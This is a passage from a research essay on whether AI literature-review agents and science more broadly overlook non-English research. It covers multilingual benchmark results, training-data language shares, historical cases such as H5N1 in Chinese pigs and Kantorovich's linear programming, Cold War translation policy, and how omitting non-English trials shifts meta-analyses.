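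When only the foreign article contained the fact, the five strongest models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found it about equally often whether the question was in English or in the article's language. Three small models, with 8 billion parameters each, did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. Capable models can therefore use a foreign source, such as a Chinese paper, when it is the only one with the answer.

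The results were very different when the researchers altered the fact in the English article, for example by changing a date or a number, so that the two articles contradicted each other. All eight models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the foreign article's answer 55.7 points more often when asked in the foreign language than in English.

The same thing happened when the researchers put the true fact in the English article and the false one in the foreign article. GPT-5.5 gave the true answer to 76.5 per cent of the questions in English but 20.4 per cent of the same questions asked in the other language.

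The second situation is more worrying for science. If a Japanese trial finds no benefit from a drug and an English trial finds one, a good review should report both. These models had two articles and no way to tell which was right, and they mostly gave whichever answer matched the question's language. Scientific papers contain more information for judging conflicting claims, such as sample sizes and methods, and Ki and colleagues say future tests should cover academic papers.

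### Newer models on the open web

Several tests from 2026 cover more recent models, though none tests literature reviews. Two compare performance in English and other languages. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 95.6 per cent of search tasks in English within three attempts, and an average of 83.0 per cent in ten other languages. In *LoWAgent* (2026), which tests how well agents operate websites, GPT-6 Luna scored 83.6 per cent in English and 9 to 16 points lower in Hindi, Bengali, Amharic and Urdu. Strong models still do worse outside English, but these tests don't show whether they use foreign-language evidence when asked a question in English.

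Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) had fluent speakers write 423 very hard questions in 13 languages for *HyperBrowseComp*. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 31.7 per cent correctly. There are no matching English questions, so the result can't measure a language gap. Scores also depended a lot on the search tool. When the researchers replaced each company's own search with Exa, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 19.2 to 26.7 per cent, while Gemini 3.7 Flash fell to 22.2 per cent.

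*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of these tests for deep research agents because it records which languages an agent searches in. It contains 200 puzzles made from Wikidata, a free database of facts. Each puzzle leads through people, places or things whose names the database lists in neither English nor Chinese, and no single language covers all of them. One puzzle involves a church named only in French and a person named only in Serbian. The best of the ten models, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 69.7 per cent of the puzzles, and the weakest solved 33.8 per cent.

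Zeng and colleagues then examined why attempts failed. In 65.7 per cent of the failures they could classify, the agent had not searched or read pages in all the languages it needed. This included 37.8 per cent where it used some of the right languages but not all, 22.2 per cent where it tried the wrong ones, and only 5.8 per cent where it stayed in English or the language of the question. In another 32.3 per cent, it reached every language it needed but did not find all the evidence there.

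Current agents therefore search in other languages when a question gives them a reason to. The puzzles give strong hints, since a clue about a Serbian town suggests searching in Serbian. A question about the best treatment for kidney stones contains no such hint, and an agent that finds plenty of English trials may never search for Japanese ones.

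## What do language models know of non-English science without searching?

An agent can search in another language without a hint in the question if its model learned in training that relevant work exists in that language. For example, a model that had learned of Japanese trials on kidney stones could look for them in Japanese. The search terms also come from training. Asta's model writes its queries before it reads any papers, so to find the Spanish research on e-reading, it would need to have learned the terms those researchers use.

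Memory can also affect which claims a model treats as settled. Ki and colleagues tested models with conflicting Wikipedia articles and found that they favour the source in the language of the question. They left out every question that a model could already answer without the articles, partly because models tend to follow evidence that agrees with what they learned earlier. A model that has learned from English papers that a drug works may therefore give too little weight to a Chinese trial that found no benefit, even if its search returns the trial.

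### How much training data is in English?

A model's memory comes from its training text, so the mix of languages in that text is a first clue to what it might recall. Some research projects publish this mix. *MrBERT* (2026) describes a model that turns text into embeddings and was trained on 6.11 trillion tokens, of which 4.12 trillion (67 per cent) were in English. Spanish came next with 8.6 per cent, followed by German (2.9), French (2.8) and Russian (2.3). The list includes no Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

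Researchers trained small models on a more even mix for *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for the programs that split text into tokens. English web pages made up 36.9 per cent of the mix, pages in 30 other languages 33.4 per cent, and mathematics and computer code most of the rest. Russian alone accounted for 18.1 per cent, Chinese for about 1.3 and Tamil for 0.1. These shares are measured in bytes, which exaggerates the amount of Russian because a Cyrillic letter takes up two bytes and an English letter one.

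English makes up 70 per cent of the first mix and 52 per cent of the second, excluding mathematics and code. Neither mix is a good guide to the much larger models behind AI research assistants, whose developers disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, including the language composition of training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Companies tend to score poorly on data properties, the group of indicators that includes language, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

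Companies that let anyone download their models are not necessarily more open about their training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offer such downloads, but all three scored in the bottom half. Wan and colleagues expect the European Union's AI Act to lead companies to disclose more about training data, but it probably had little effect before they finished scoring.

Even a full list of the languages in a model's training data would not show how much of the text in each language is science. CNKI sells most of its full texts by subscription, so a model may well have been trained on far more Chinese news than Chinese chemistry. Developers may also filter out some scientific material, including text on dangerous subjects.

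### Facts learned in one language and needed in another

A model can learn a fact from German text and fail to recall it when someone asks in English. Recalling a fact in a different language from the one it was learned in is called cross-lingual knowledge transfer. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. One such article, in German, is about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. A model's training data probably includes this fact many times in German and seldom, if ever, in Korean.

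The team sampled 100 such articles per language, each with at least 100 views in 2023. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each, and people checked them and discarded the unsuitable ones. This left 384 questions, which the team translated into the other 11 languages, making 4,608 versions. The models had to answer without searching or seeing the article. Two scores summarise the results:

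overall score = questions answered correctly in both languages ÷ all questions

transfer score = questions answered correctly in both languages ÷ questions answered correctly in the original language

The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro, had an overall score of 41.6 per cent and a transfer score of 65.0 per cent. It therefore failed to answer about a third of the questions in the original language, and about a third of the rest when the language changed. Small open models had overall scores between 1.6 and 8.7 per cent.

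Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, repeated the test with 20 models, including several from 2026.

| Model | Tested by | Correct in the original language | Correct in both languages | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Goldman and colleagues | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | Goldman and colleagues | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Goldman and colleagues | 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
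| Gemini 3 Flash | Bajpai and colleagues | 69% | about 53% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Bajpai and colleagues | 53% | about 37% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Bajpai and colleagues | 56% | about 37% | 67.0% |

For the first three models, dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the accuracy in the original language. For the last three, multiplying the original-language accuracy by the transfer score gives the approximate overall score. The two teams used different prompts and different models to mark the answers, so small differences between their results mean little. Stronger models have since appeared.

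Bajpai and colleagues point out a flaw in the transfer score. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time in every language. Half the times it answers correctly in German, it will answer wrongly in Korean, which looks like failed transfer even though the language made no difference. The team therefore asked each question ten times and compared a model's success rates in the original language and the others. By this measure, Gemini 3 Flash kept 85 per cent of its success rate when the language changed, and Claude Opus 4.7 kept 74 per cent.

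Progress is also slower on the better measure, the share of its success rate that a model keeps when the language changes. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, that share rose only from 82 to 85 per cent. The transfer score rose from 66 to 78 per cent, mostly because the newer model recalled more facts overall. Bajpai and colleagues describe progress on this kind of recall as stalled, while two multilingual reasoning tests are nearly solved. "Stalled" may be too strong, since the median rose from 65 to 75 per cent in their own comparison of models from before and after January 2025.

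### Why the alphabet matters

Language models transfer facts best between languages that share a script. In the original test, Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100 per cent from German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but use the same alphabet, and only 23.5 per cent from Portuguese to Japanese. The 20 newer models kept an average of 79 per cent of their success rate after a change to a language with the same script, compared with 62 per cent for a different script.

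The amount of training text in the language of the question seems to matter less. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports almost the same score for GPT-5 when facts from one widely used language are asked about in another (45.8) as when they are asked about in a language with less text (45.3). It gives much lower scores for the same Gemini model than Bajpai and colleagues do, so the two papers probably calculate scores differently.

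This suggests that an assistant working in English can recall facts from Spanish or Portuguese papers more easily than facts from Chinese, Japanese or Korean ones. Global indexes also only partly cover the large national databases of Chinese and Japanese papers, so the assistant's memory may help least in the languages with the most papers missing from those indexes.

### Is the knowledge missing or only hard to reach?

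Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly helpful hints. Its overall score was 34.5 per cent with no hint and 35.3 per cent when told to use its knowledge from other languages if that would help. Naming the right language raised the score to 41.4 per cent, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4 per cent. When the researchers supplied the article's text in its original language, the score rose to 94.3 per cent. The model could usually answer from foreign-language text it was given, but often couldn't recall such information from its training.

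Models can recall some of this knowledge if they reason in a different language. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested six models on the same questions. Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points when the models reasoned in the language of the question before answering, and by 9 when they reasoned in English. It rose by 15, to 53.1 per cent, when they first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language to reason in. That was slightly higher than the 51.0 per cent they reached when told which language the fact came from.

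In a second test, the method also raised accuracy by 16 points on facts that Wikipedia covers in all of the test's languages. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact in English even though its training data probably included that fact in English.

Models don't usually choose their language this way. Bajpai and colleagues found that about 96 per cent of the tokens in Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning on the translated ECLeKTic questions were English. An agent that plans its searches in English may miss Japanese research that it could have remembered by reasoning in Japanese, though nobody seems to have tested this with research questions.

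Bajpai and colleagues consider recall without a search less important in practice, because search is easily available. They are right about looking up a single fact, as the 94.3 per cent result supports. A literature review is different because the model first has to decide what to search for.

ECLeKTic is only indirect evidence about science, because its annotators wanted facts tied to one language community and so discarded questions about scientific facts. Scientific knowledge may cross languages more easily, since many findings also appear in English abstracts and often include names and formulas in Latin letters. However, the test rests on the assumption that each fact appears many times in the training data in its original language. A typical paper in a Japanese society journal probably appears once or twice, if at all, so a model may not have learned its findings in any language.

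### Research that only other Wikipedias cite

Wikipedia is a common source of training text and cites a great deal of research. *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias* (Taylor, 2026) analysed more than 5.4 million research articles cited in at least one of 36 language editions. The English edition does not cite 2.3 million of them, about 43 per cent. The larger non-English editions tended to have a higher share of citations found in no other edition.

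Some of these "research articles" may be books. *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twenty-one multilingual Wikipedias*, a similar study, covered more than 4 million publications, including 2 million books and just over 1 million journal papers.

Taylor concludes that a model trained only on the English Wikipedia risks an English-centred bias. The count supports this, because such a model would miss whatever the other editions report about 2.3 million works. But a large share of those works could themselves be in English, because an article in the French Wikipedia can cite an English paper, and researchers almost everywhere cite mostly English papers.

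The count also doesn't measure what any model has learned. A developer may include many editions of Wikipedia in the training data, and a paper not cited in the English edition may appear elsewhere in that data. A model can learn little from a citation alone except that the paper exists. That could still help an agent decide where to search, but Taylor did not test any models.

### Which papers do models recommend from memory?

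Asking a model for important papers without letting it search tests its memory more directly. *Who Gets Recommended?* did this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4, a Chinese model. The researchers asked for 50 papers and, separately, 50 scholars in each of four fields: machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. They asked three times and compared the answers with their own lists of important papers and scholars, based on citation counts and expert judgement.

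In the study, 20 per cent of the papers Claude recommended counted as accurate, compared with 15 per cent of GPT-4o's and 3 per cent of GLM-4's. The researchers counted a paper as false if they couldn't find its title in OpenAlex or if it had fewer than 100 citations. These rules would reject most non-English papers, including real and relevant ones, because OpenAlex lacks many of them and few have 100 recorded citations.

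The recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on the comparison list, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen that list partly by citation count. In other studies that the paper reviews, models favoured famous work. Petiska (2023) had ChatGPT write literature reviews in ten areas of environmental science and found that it favoured older, highly cited articles from well-known journals. Algaba and colleagues (2024) had models produce reference lists for recent articles and found that they favoured highly cited papers more than human authors do. This bias probably works against papers in languages other than English.

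For scholars, the models' answers were closer to reality. All three models named a somewhat higher proportion of people from developing countries than the comparison list contained, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained the models to avoid bias.

We can learn almost nothing about language from this. The study counts a country as developed if it has a "very high" score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. That puts Japan, South Korea, Germany and Argentina in the same group as the United States, and China and India in the other. A model could therefore seem to favour developing countries by naming only Chinese and Indian scientists who publish in English, or developed countries by recommending dozens of papers in Japanese and German. The choice of fields makes the problem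 worse, because AI researchers publish overwhelmingly in English wherever they live.

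## Which important findings were overlooked because of their language?

Scientists abroad have taken months or decades to notice important findings published in Chinese, Russian or Japanese. Language was rarely the only reason, and at least two of the best-known authors also got little attention for their work in English. The clearest case of a delay due to language is a Chinese-language report of bird flu in pigs, which reached the World Health Organization (WHO) seven months late.

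A fair test for each case is whether people abroad would have noticed the finding if it had been published in English at the same time, though the answer is always partly a guess. The table includes Mendel, who wrote in a leading scientific language, for comparison.

| Finding | First publication | First English version | Wide recognition abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu in pigs | January 2004, Chinese | Translation under way in August 2004 | August 2004 |
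| Linear programming (Kantorovich) | 1939, Russian | 1960 | From 1956 |
| Diffraction by sharp edges (Ufimtsev) | 1962, Russian | 1971 | Mid-1970s |
| Umami (Ikeda) | 1909, Japanese | Short paper in 1912, translation in 2002 | Around 2000 |
| Artemisinin | 1977, Chinese | 1979 | Early 1980s |
| Laws of inheritance (Mendel) | 1866, German | 1901 | 1900 |

### Bird flu in Chinese pigs

In January 2004, the virologist Chen Hualan and her colleagues reported in a Chinese veterinary journal that the H5N1 virus had infected pigs in southeast China the year before. A second paper followed in May, with similar results from pigs tested in 2001 and 2003. H5N1 was then spreading through poultry in southeast Asia. By August, the epidemic had led to the destruction of more than 100 million chickens, and 26 of the 37 people known to have caught the virus in Vietnam and Thailand had died.

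Infected pigs are especially worrying because they can also carry human flu. The two viruses could exchange genes inside a pig and produce a strain that spreads easily between people. The abstract of the January paper ended with a call for urgent attention to pandemic preparedness. But as Cyranoski (2004) reported in *Bird flu data languish in Chinese journals*, the results attracted no attention outside China until Chen presented them at a symposium in Beijing on 20 August. The WHO and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) then hurried to get the papers translated.

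Flu researchers would very probably have noticed an English paper within days, since they were watching for H5N1 in pigs. When *Nature* reported the virus in Indonesian pigs in May 2005, the University of Minnesota's news service, CIDRAP News, quickly covered it in *Indonesian pigs have avian flu virus; bird cases double in China*. But *Nature* has far more readers than any veterinary journal, so this comparison overstates how much publishing in English alone would have helped.

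Poor official communication also played a part. According to CIDRAP News' *China confirms avian flu in pigs, but clarification needed* (2004), China's agriculture ministry insisted the findings were already public, while the FAO said it had received no official report. A press official at China's health ministry was as surprised as the WHO and had no information on the subject. So at least one Chinese office with an obvious interest in the papers seems to have missed them, even though its staff could read them.

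News of an outbreak can also come late for reasons unrelated to language. A man in Beijing died of H5N1 in November 2003, but Chinese scientists published the case only in June 2006, in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. CIDRAP News' *China had human H5N1 case in late 2003* (2006) reports that they then asked the journal to withdraw the letter without explaining why. The pig researchers, by contrast, had published openly, so secrecy cannot explain why nobody at the WHO or FAO knew of their papers.

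It is hard to judge how much the delay mattered. Chen later described the amount of virus in the pigs as "extremely small", according to Chinese press reports. The agriculture ministry said it had found no infected pigs in 2004, which contradicted what Chen had told the symposium. An FAO official wanted to know whether the infected pigs had fallen ill, because farmers would struggle to spot healthy carriers. The two agencies could have started asking such questions in January.

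### Kantorovich's planning method

Linear programming is a way of finding the best plan when resources are limited, for example how to divide work among machines so that a factory produces as much as possible. In mathematical terms, the planner chooses quantities x₁ to xₙ, none of them negative, to maximise a total

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

while keeping other sums of the same form, such as the hours each machine runs, within fixed limits.

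In *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1939), the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich presented a method for solving what are now called linear programming problems. His work was virtually unknown in the West until 1956, according to a biography from INFORMS, the American society for operations research. By then George Dantzig had independently developed another method in the United States, which American and British researchers came to regard as the origin of linear programming.

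In 1956, the economist Tjalling Koopmans asked Kantorovich for an article on moving freight by rail. Kantorovich sent it along with his 1939 work. Koopmans arranged for a translation of the 1939 work, which the journal *Management Science* published in 1960, 21 years after the original. In *A Note About Kantorovich's Paper, “Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production”*, Koopmans (1960) judged that every problem in it would now count as linear programming. Based on the details in Charnes and Cooper's response, *On Some Works of Kantorovich, Koopmans and Others* (1962), the translation runs to 57 pages, so Western readers had missed a substantial work.

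Publishing in English in 1939 might not have helped much. The freight article that Koopmans requested came out in English in 1942, in the foreign-language edition of a Soviet journal, and it too remained little known for 14 years. The war must explain part of that. Soviet planners could read the 1939 work but largely ignored it, partly because its method assigned scarce resources values that looked too much like market prices. Nobody yet had the computers needed to solve the largest problems.

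The loss to the West was also limited. Dantzig had a working method by 1947, so an English edition could have saved at most eight years. After that, the language barrier mainly hurt Kantorovich, who got little credit abroad until Koopmans took an interest. Kantorovich and Koopmans shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1975.

### Stealth aircraft, umami and artemisinin

Pyotr Ufimtsev's 1962 book gave a way to calculate how radio waves scatter from sharp edges. In the mid-1970s, engineers at the American company Lockheed used it to predict how a body made of flat panels would reflect radar, and this work led to the F-117 stealth aircraft. The engineers could read the book because the US Air Force translated it in 1971.

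An English edition in 1962 would probably have found few readers who wanted to build a stealth aircraft. Lockheed needed a military customer for stealth and computers fast enough to do the calculations, and it did not have both until the 1970s. The translation was still valuable because if the Air Force had waited for Lockheed to request it, Lockheed's engineers would first have had to learn that a Russian book on diffraction could help them.

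Kikunae Ikeda, a chemist in Tokyo, found in 1908 that glutamate gives seaweed broth its savoury taste, which he named umami. In a paper written in Japanese the following year, he argued that umami was a basic taste like sweet or salty. Many Western scientists doubted this until about 2000, when biologists began to identify receptors for glutamate on the tongue. *Chemical Senses* published an English translation of his paper in 2002.

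Ikeda presented his result in English at a chemistry congress in New York in 1912, so a lack of translation probably doesn't explain why it was overlooked. Western food companies were also adding monosodium glutamate, the seasoning based on his discovery, to their products long before 2000. Scientists lacked evidence that would convince people whose cuisines had no name for the taste, and publishing in English in 1909 would probably not have supplied it.

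Secrecy delayed artemisinin more than language did. In the early 1970s, Chinese researchers working on a secret military project discovered that an extract of sweet wormwood was effective against malaria. They published artemisinin's chemical structure in Chinese in 1977 and an English account in 1979, so language accounts for at most two years of a delay that lasted most of a decade. Doctors abroad then took many more years to adopt the drug, even though English papers were available.

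### Overlooked in a leading language

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866 in German, then one of the main languages of science. The scientific society in Brünn (now Brno) printed his paper in its journal, which it sent to more than a hundred institutions, and Mendel wrote about his results to Carl Nägeli, a leading botanist. Hardly anyone recognised the importance of the results until 1900, when other botanists reported similar findings.

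Mendel wrote in German, which Nägeli read, so language can't explain why Nägeli overlooked his work. Mendel's journal was obscure, and few botanists at the time counted offspring and calculated ratios as he did. If he had written in Czech, people would probably now blame the language for his neglect.

As with Mendel, language may not fully explain why Kantorovich and Ikeda were overlooked, since readers of their own language, or of English, could have taken up their ideas sooner and didn't. The bird flu finding is a clearer example of a language barrier because it required no change in thinking; WHO staff already knew why an infected pig mattered.

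### Did American firms repeat Soviet work on relay circuits?

The evidence is poor for a popular story from the Cold War that American firms spent large sums on relay circuit research that a Soviet journal had already published. Relays are electrically operated switches, which engineers used to build telephone exchanges and some early computers. The story is plausible because few American engineers read Russian.

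By 1957, it was common to accuse American government and industry of often paying to discover facts that Soviet scientists had already reported. Papers Past's *U.S. Fails To Use Soviet Science Reports* (1957), a New Zealand newspaper's summary of a *New York Times* article, repeats the accusation but names no firm or discovery.

Lunc's *Priložénié matričnoj buléskoj algébry k analizu i sintézu réléjno-kontaktnyh shém* (1950) could be the neglected Soviet work. It applies Boolean matrix algebra, which uses only the values 0 and 1, to relay networks. At three pages, it could contain an important theorem, but it could hardly have replaced a large engineering programme. An American journal of logic reviewed it in 1956, so English-speaking specialists had some chance to learn of it.

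Anthony Oettinger, who had built an automatic Russian–English dictionary at Harvard, published an essay in 1965 with the subtitle "the Birth of a Myth". ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of an American committee on machine translation, cites the essay in connection with "a claim of duplicated research". The report doesn't specify the claim, so the citation doesn't prove that Oettinger meant the relay story. But he sat on the committee, and its members clearly saw no reason to repeat stories of duplicated research as fact.

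The two countries also knew more of each other's work on switching circuits than the story implies. A Moscow publisher issued a Russian translation of a book on the subject from the Harvard laboratory where Oettinger worked, Aiken, Burkhart and colleagues' *Sintéz eléktronnyh vyčislitél'nyh i upravláúščih shém* (1954). A US government service translated Roginskiy's *Elements of the Structural Synthesis of Control Relay Circuits* (1959) in full. A once-secret article from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, lists four Soviet communications journals that were available in full in English.

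The editor of that Russian edition, Viktor Shestakov, had himself lost credit for an important idea about relays. *Switching Theory in USSR* (Stanković and Astola, 2011) reports that he wrote up an algebra of switching circuits in January 1935 but did not publish it at the time. The American engineer Claude Shannon published a similar idea in 1938 and became famous for it. Shestakov's manuscript would have gone just as unnoticed in English, because it was unpublished.

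Researchers in the two countries certainly duplicated some work, as Kantorovich and Dantzig did. But without a named firm, project or budget, the anecdote about relay circuits is unproven and probably exaggerated.

### Was there a shortage of translation?

The American government responded to fears of missing Soviet science with money and machines. The *New York Times* article appeared seven weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In it, officials estimated that 200 of the 1,200 Soviet scientific publications each year were of major importance to American scientists, but the government was sponsoring translations of only 30. Moscow's institute for scientific information had a permanent staff of 2,300. Its nearest American counterpart had 35 people, who handled only research done under American government contracts.

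The National Defense Education Act of 1958 required the National Science Foundation to set up a science information service. *The role of the first artificial Earth satellite in improving scientific information* links this provision to the Soviet lead in space. By 1960, federal agencies were supporting 11 groups working on machine translation. In *The dostoevsky machine in Georgetown*, Gordin describes the technology as partly a response to a "perceived crisis".

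Witnesses told Congress that human translators could not keep up. One witness, a linguist at the University of Texas, said that translating Russian nuclear physics might take almost as many people as American universities had trained in nuclear physics itself. The Central Intelligence Agency estimated the available Soviet scientific and technical literature at 780 million words a year, according to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960).

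ALPAC came to nearly the opposite conclusion six years later. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract, used about 300 in an average month, and could have doubled its output immediately. About 500 translators were looking for work through the federal employment office, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The National Science Foundation was paying for complete translations of 30 journals, one of which had a circulation of only 200.

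ALPAC asked 45 information centres, mostly government-run, whether a lack of translators had limited their work. Of the 25 that replied, nine clearly said yes, but seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts. The committee therefore considered the shortage a budget problem. It concluded that all Soviet literature "for which there is any obvious demand" was already being translated.

Translating everything would have been expensive but conceivable. ALPAC found that agencies paid between $9 and $66 per thousand words. At those prices, 780 million words would have cost between $7 million and $51 million a year, compared with the roughly $13 million the government was spending on all translation. ALPAC opposed translating material without a definite reader, because doing so would waste money and delay the translations people had requested. Journals supported by the National Science Foundation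 already took 15 to 26 weeks to come out in English.

ALPAC's evidence about translators is convincing, but its use of demand to measure need is less convincing, because people can't request a paper they have never heard of. Nobody at the WHO asked for Chen's papers in January 2004, and Kantorovich had to send Koopmans the 1939 work unasked. The Air Force's translation of Ufimtsev was ready when Lockheed needed it, although the committee had called it futile to guess what someone might one day want translated.

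American chemists surveyed in 1962 preferred to learn about Soviet work through English abstracts, English reviews of Soviet progress, and translations of single articles on request. Only half as many wanted entire journals translated as wanted translations on request. The survey suggests that they lacked abstracts and reviews, which they could have used to choose articles to request. Soviet journals had once printed abstracts in English and French, but had stopped.

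The committee also pointed out that American scientists were fortunate because most science was in English. As with today's databases, the share in English depended on who compiled the index. In a 1965 survey that ALPAC cites, 76 per cent of a sample from *Physics Abstracts* was in English and 14 per cent in Russian. In a smaller sample from the Soviet index *Referativny Zhurnal*, 63 per cent was in English and 24 per cent in Russian.

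### Why famous cases give no rate

We know about these findings only because people later recognised their importance and traced them to the earlier publications. Koopmans made this possible for Kantorovich. If researchers never rediscover a result, or rediscover it without checking old Korean journals for a predecessor, the earlier paper remains overlooked.

Famous cases prove that findings are overlooked because of their language, but they don't show how often this happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that historians knew of 20 cases. The total would be 40 if they eventually trace half of all such cases, and 20,000 if they trace one in a thousand. They couldn't tell which total was right from the 20 known cases alone.

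Anecdotes can also make language seem a more important cause of neglect than it is. People rarely tell stories about the many Russian and Japanese papers that colleagues abroad read promptly. Plenty of English papers also go unread, so the number of neglected papers in other languages means little without the equivalent number for English.

To estimate how often important findings are overlooked because of their language, researchers need to start with a defined set of papers. Studies of medical reviews do this when they measure the effect of leaving out non-English trials. ALPAC describes an early attempt from 1962, in which researchers sent translated articles from three Soviet journals to the editors of comparable American journals, whose referees judged whether each article was good enough to publish.

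| Soviet journal | Articles | Acceptable to the American journals |
|---|---|---|
| *Sechenov Physiological Journal of the USSR* | 36 | 31% |
| *Biophysics* | 41 | 23% |
| *Problems of Oncology* | 25 | 76% |

ALPAC took these results as a sign that the government was translating too much. But about 39 per cent of the 102 articles met the standard of an American journal, and the referees thought another eight from *Biophysics* would suit a different one. ALPAC doesn't report how many American manuscripts the same referees would have accepted, so we can't tell whether that rate is low.

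The study can't be used to estimate how many findings like Kantorovich's were overlooked in Soviet journals, because it measured ordinary quality and most publishable papers are not important discoveries. It does give a small hint of the harm done by delay, since the referees said that two more of the cancer papers would once have been acceptable but were no longer new enough.

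## Does leaving out non-English studies change scientific conclusions?

Reviews of ordinary medical treatments usually reach much the same conclusion with or without non-English studies. Conclusions in ecology and traditional medicine are more likely to change, and in one case, on abandoned rice fields in Japan, the result reversed. Most of this evidence comes from systematic reviews, which use a stated method to look for every study on a question, and from meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Researchers can test the effect of leaving out non-English studies by removing them from a meta-analysis and recalculating the result.

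### How a missing study affects the average

A meta-analysis calculates a weighted average. A study's weight is usually 1 divided by the square of its standard error (a measure of uncertainty), so precise studies, which are mostly large ones, count for more:

pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 ÷ SEᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the effect found in study i and SEᵢ is its standard error. The standard error of the pooled effect is 1 ÷ √Σwᵢ. Many meta-analyses also allow for real differences between studies, which makes the weights more equal.

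In an invented example, two English trials have tested a drug for high blood pressure. The smaller one found a reduction of 10 points with a standard error of 2, so its weight is 0.25. The larger one found a reduction of 5 points with a standard error of 1, so its weight is 1. The pooled reduction is (2.5 + 5) ÷ 1.25, or 6 points. A reviewer then finds a Japanese trial as precise as the larger English one.

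| Trials included | Pooled reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two English trials | 6.0 points | 4.2 to 7.8 |
| Plus a Japanese trial that found 6 points | 6.0 points | 4.7 to 7.3 |
| Plus a Japanese trial that found 1.5 points | 4.0 points | 2.7 to 5.3 |

If the Japanese trial's result is similar to those of the English trials, including it only makes the estimate more precise. If it found a reduction of 1.5 points, a doctor who wants a reduction of at least 5 points would prescribe the drug based on the two English trials but not based on all three.

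The shift is easy to calculate:

change in pooled effect = non-English share of the total weight × (non-English average − English average)

In the last row, this is 0.44 × (1.5 − 6), or −2 points. Leaving out non-English studies therefore makes a large difference only if they make up much of the evidence and their results differ from the English ones.

### Do negative results stay in the local language?

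Results could differ between languages if researchers send their successes to English journals and their failures to local ones. Egger, Zellweger-Zähner and colleagues (1997), in *Language bias in randomised controlled trials published in English and German*, tested this by comparing articles by the same authors. They searched five leading German-language journals by hand for randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments at random. For each trial, they then searched Medline, the main American medical database, for an English trial report by the same first author from around the same time. They found 62 pairs and analysed 40, after excluding 19 in which both articles reported the same trial and three that lacked p-values.

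Of the English articles, 62 per cent reported a statistically significant difference in the main outcome, compared with 35 per cent of the German ones. The odds of publication in English were 3.75 times as high for a trial with a significant result as for one without, although with so few pairs the true figure could plausibly be from 1.25 to 11.3. Assessors who did not know who had written the articles rated their quality as similar in both languages.

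German-language journals have since published fewer trials, with the average falling from as many as 11.2 per journal per year in 1970–1986 to 1.7 in 2002–2004, according to Jia, Huang and colleagues (2020) in *Assessment of Language and Indexing Biases Among Chinese-Sponsored Randomized Clinical Trials*. They looked for the same bias in China, where researchers still often publish in the national language.

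Jia and colleagues started from public registries of trials instead of databases of articles, so their sample didn't depend on where or whether a trial was published. They found 891 drug trials that Chinese researchers had started in 2008 or later and completed by the end of 2014, then searched three English and four Chinese databases for the results. By August 2019, researchers had published 470 of the trials, 368 in English and 102 in Chinese. Jia and colleagues called a result positive if the new treatment did significantly better than the alternative or, in trials designed to show that two treatments work equally well, if the trial showed that they did. Their counts, which leave out two trials with unclear results, show what reviewers would find depending on which languages they searched.

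| What the reviewer includes | Trials | Share with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in English | 366 | 75% |
| Articles in any language in the English databases | 393 | 73% |
| All articles, including those only in Chinese databases | 468 | 69% |

Only 46 per cent of the Chinese articles were positive, but there were too few of them to change the overall share much. The paper's main figures suggest a larger bias. It reports that positive trials were more likely than negative ones to appear in English, by a factor of 3.9 in the Chinese registry and 3.2 in the English registries. These factors appear to be ratios of odds, not probabilities, because 85 per cent of the positive trials in the Chinese registry and 60 per cent of the negative ones appeared in English.

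The English databases included 27 of the 102 Chinese articles. Jia and colleagues had expected these databases to favour Chinese articles with positive results, but only 9 of the 27 were positive, compared with 38 of the 75 missing articles. The excess of positive trials in the English databases therefore came from the articles in English.

Registered trials may differ from the rest of the Chinese literature. Jia and colleagues estimate, in unpublished work, that Chinese researchers may have published as many as 44,000 trials in Chinese in 2016, compared with fewer than 1,000 in English. But in their registered sample, 78 per cent of the published trials were in English. The bias among unregistered trials could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

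### Japanese rice fields and other ecological evidence

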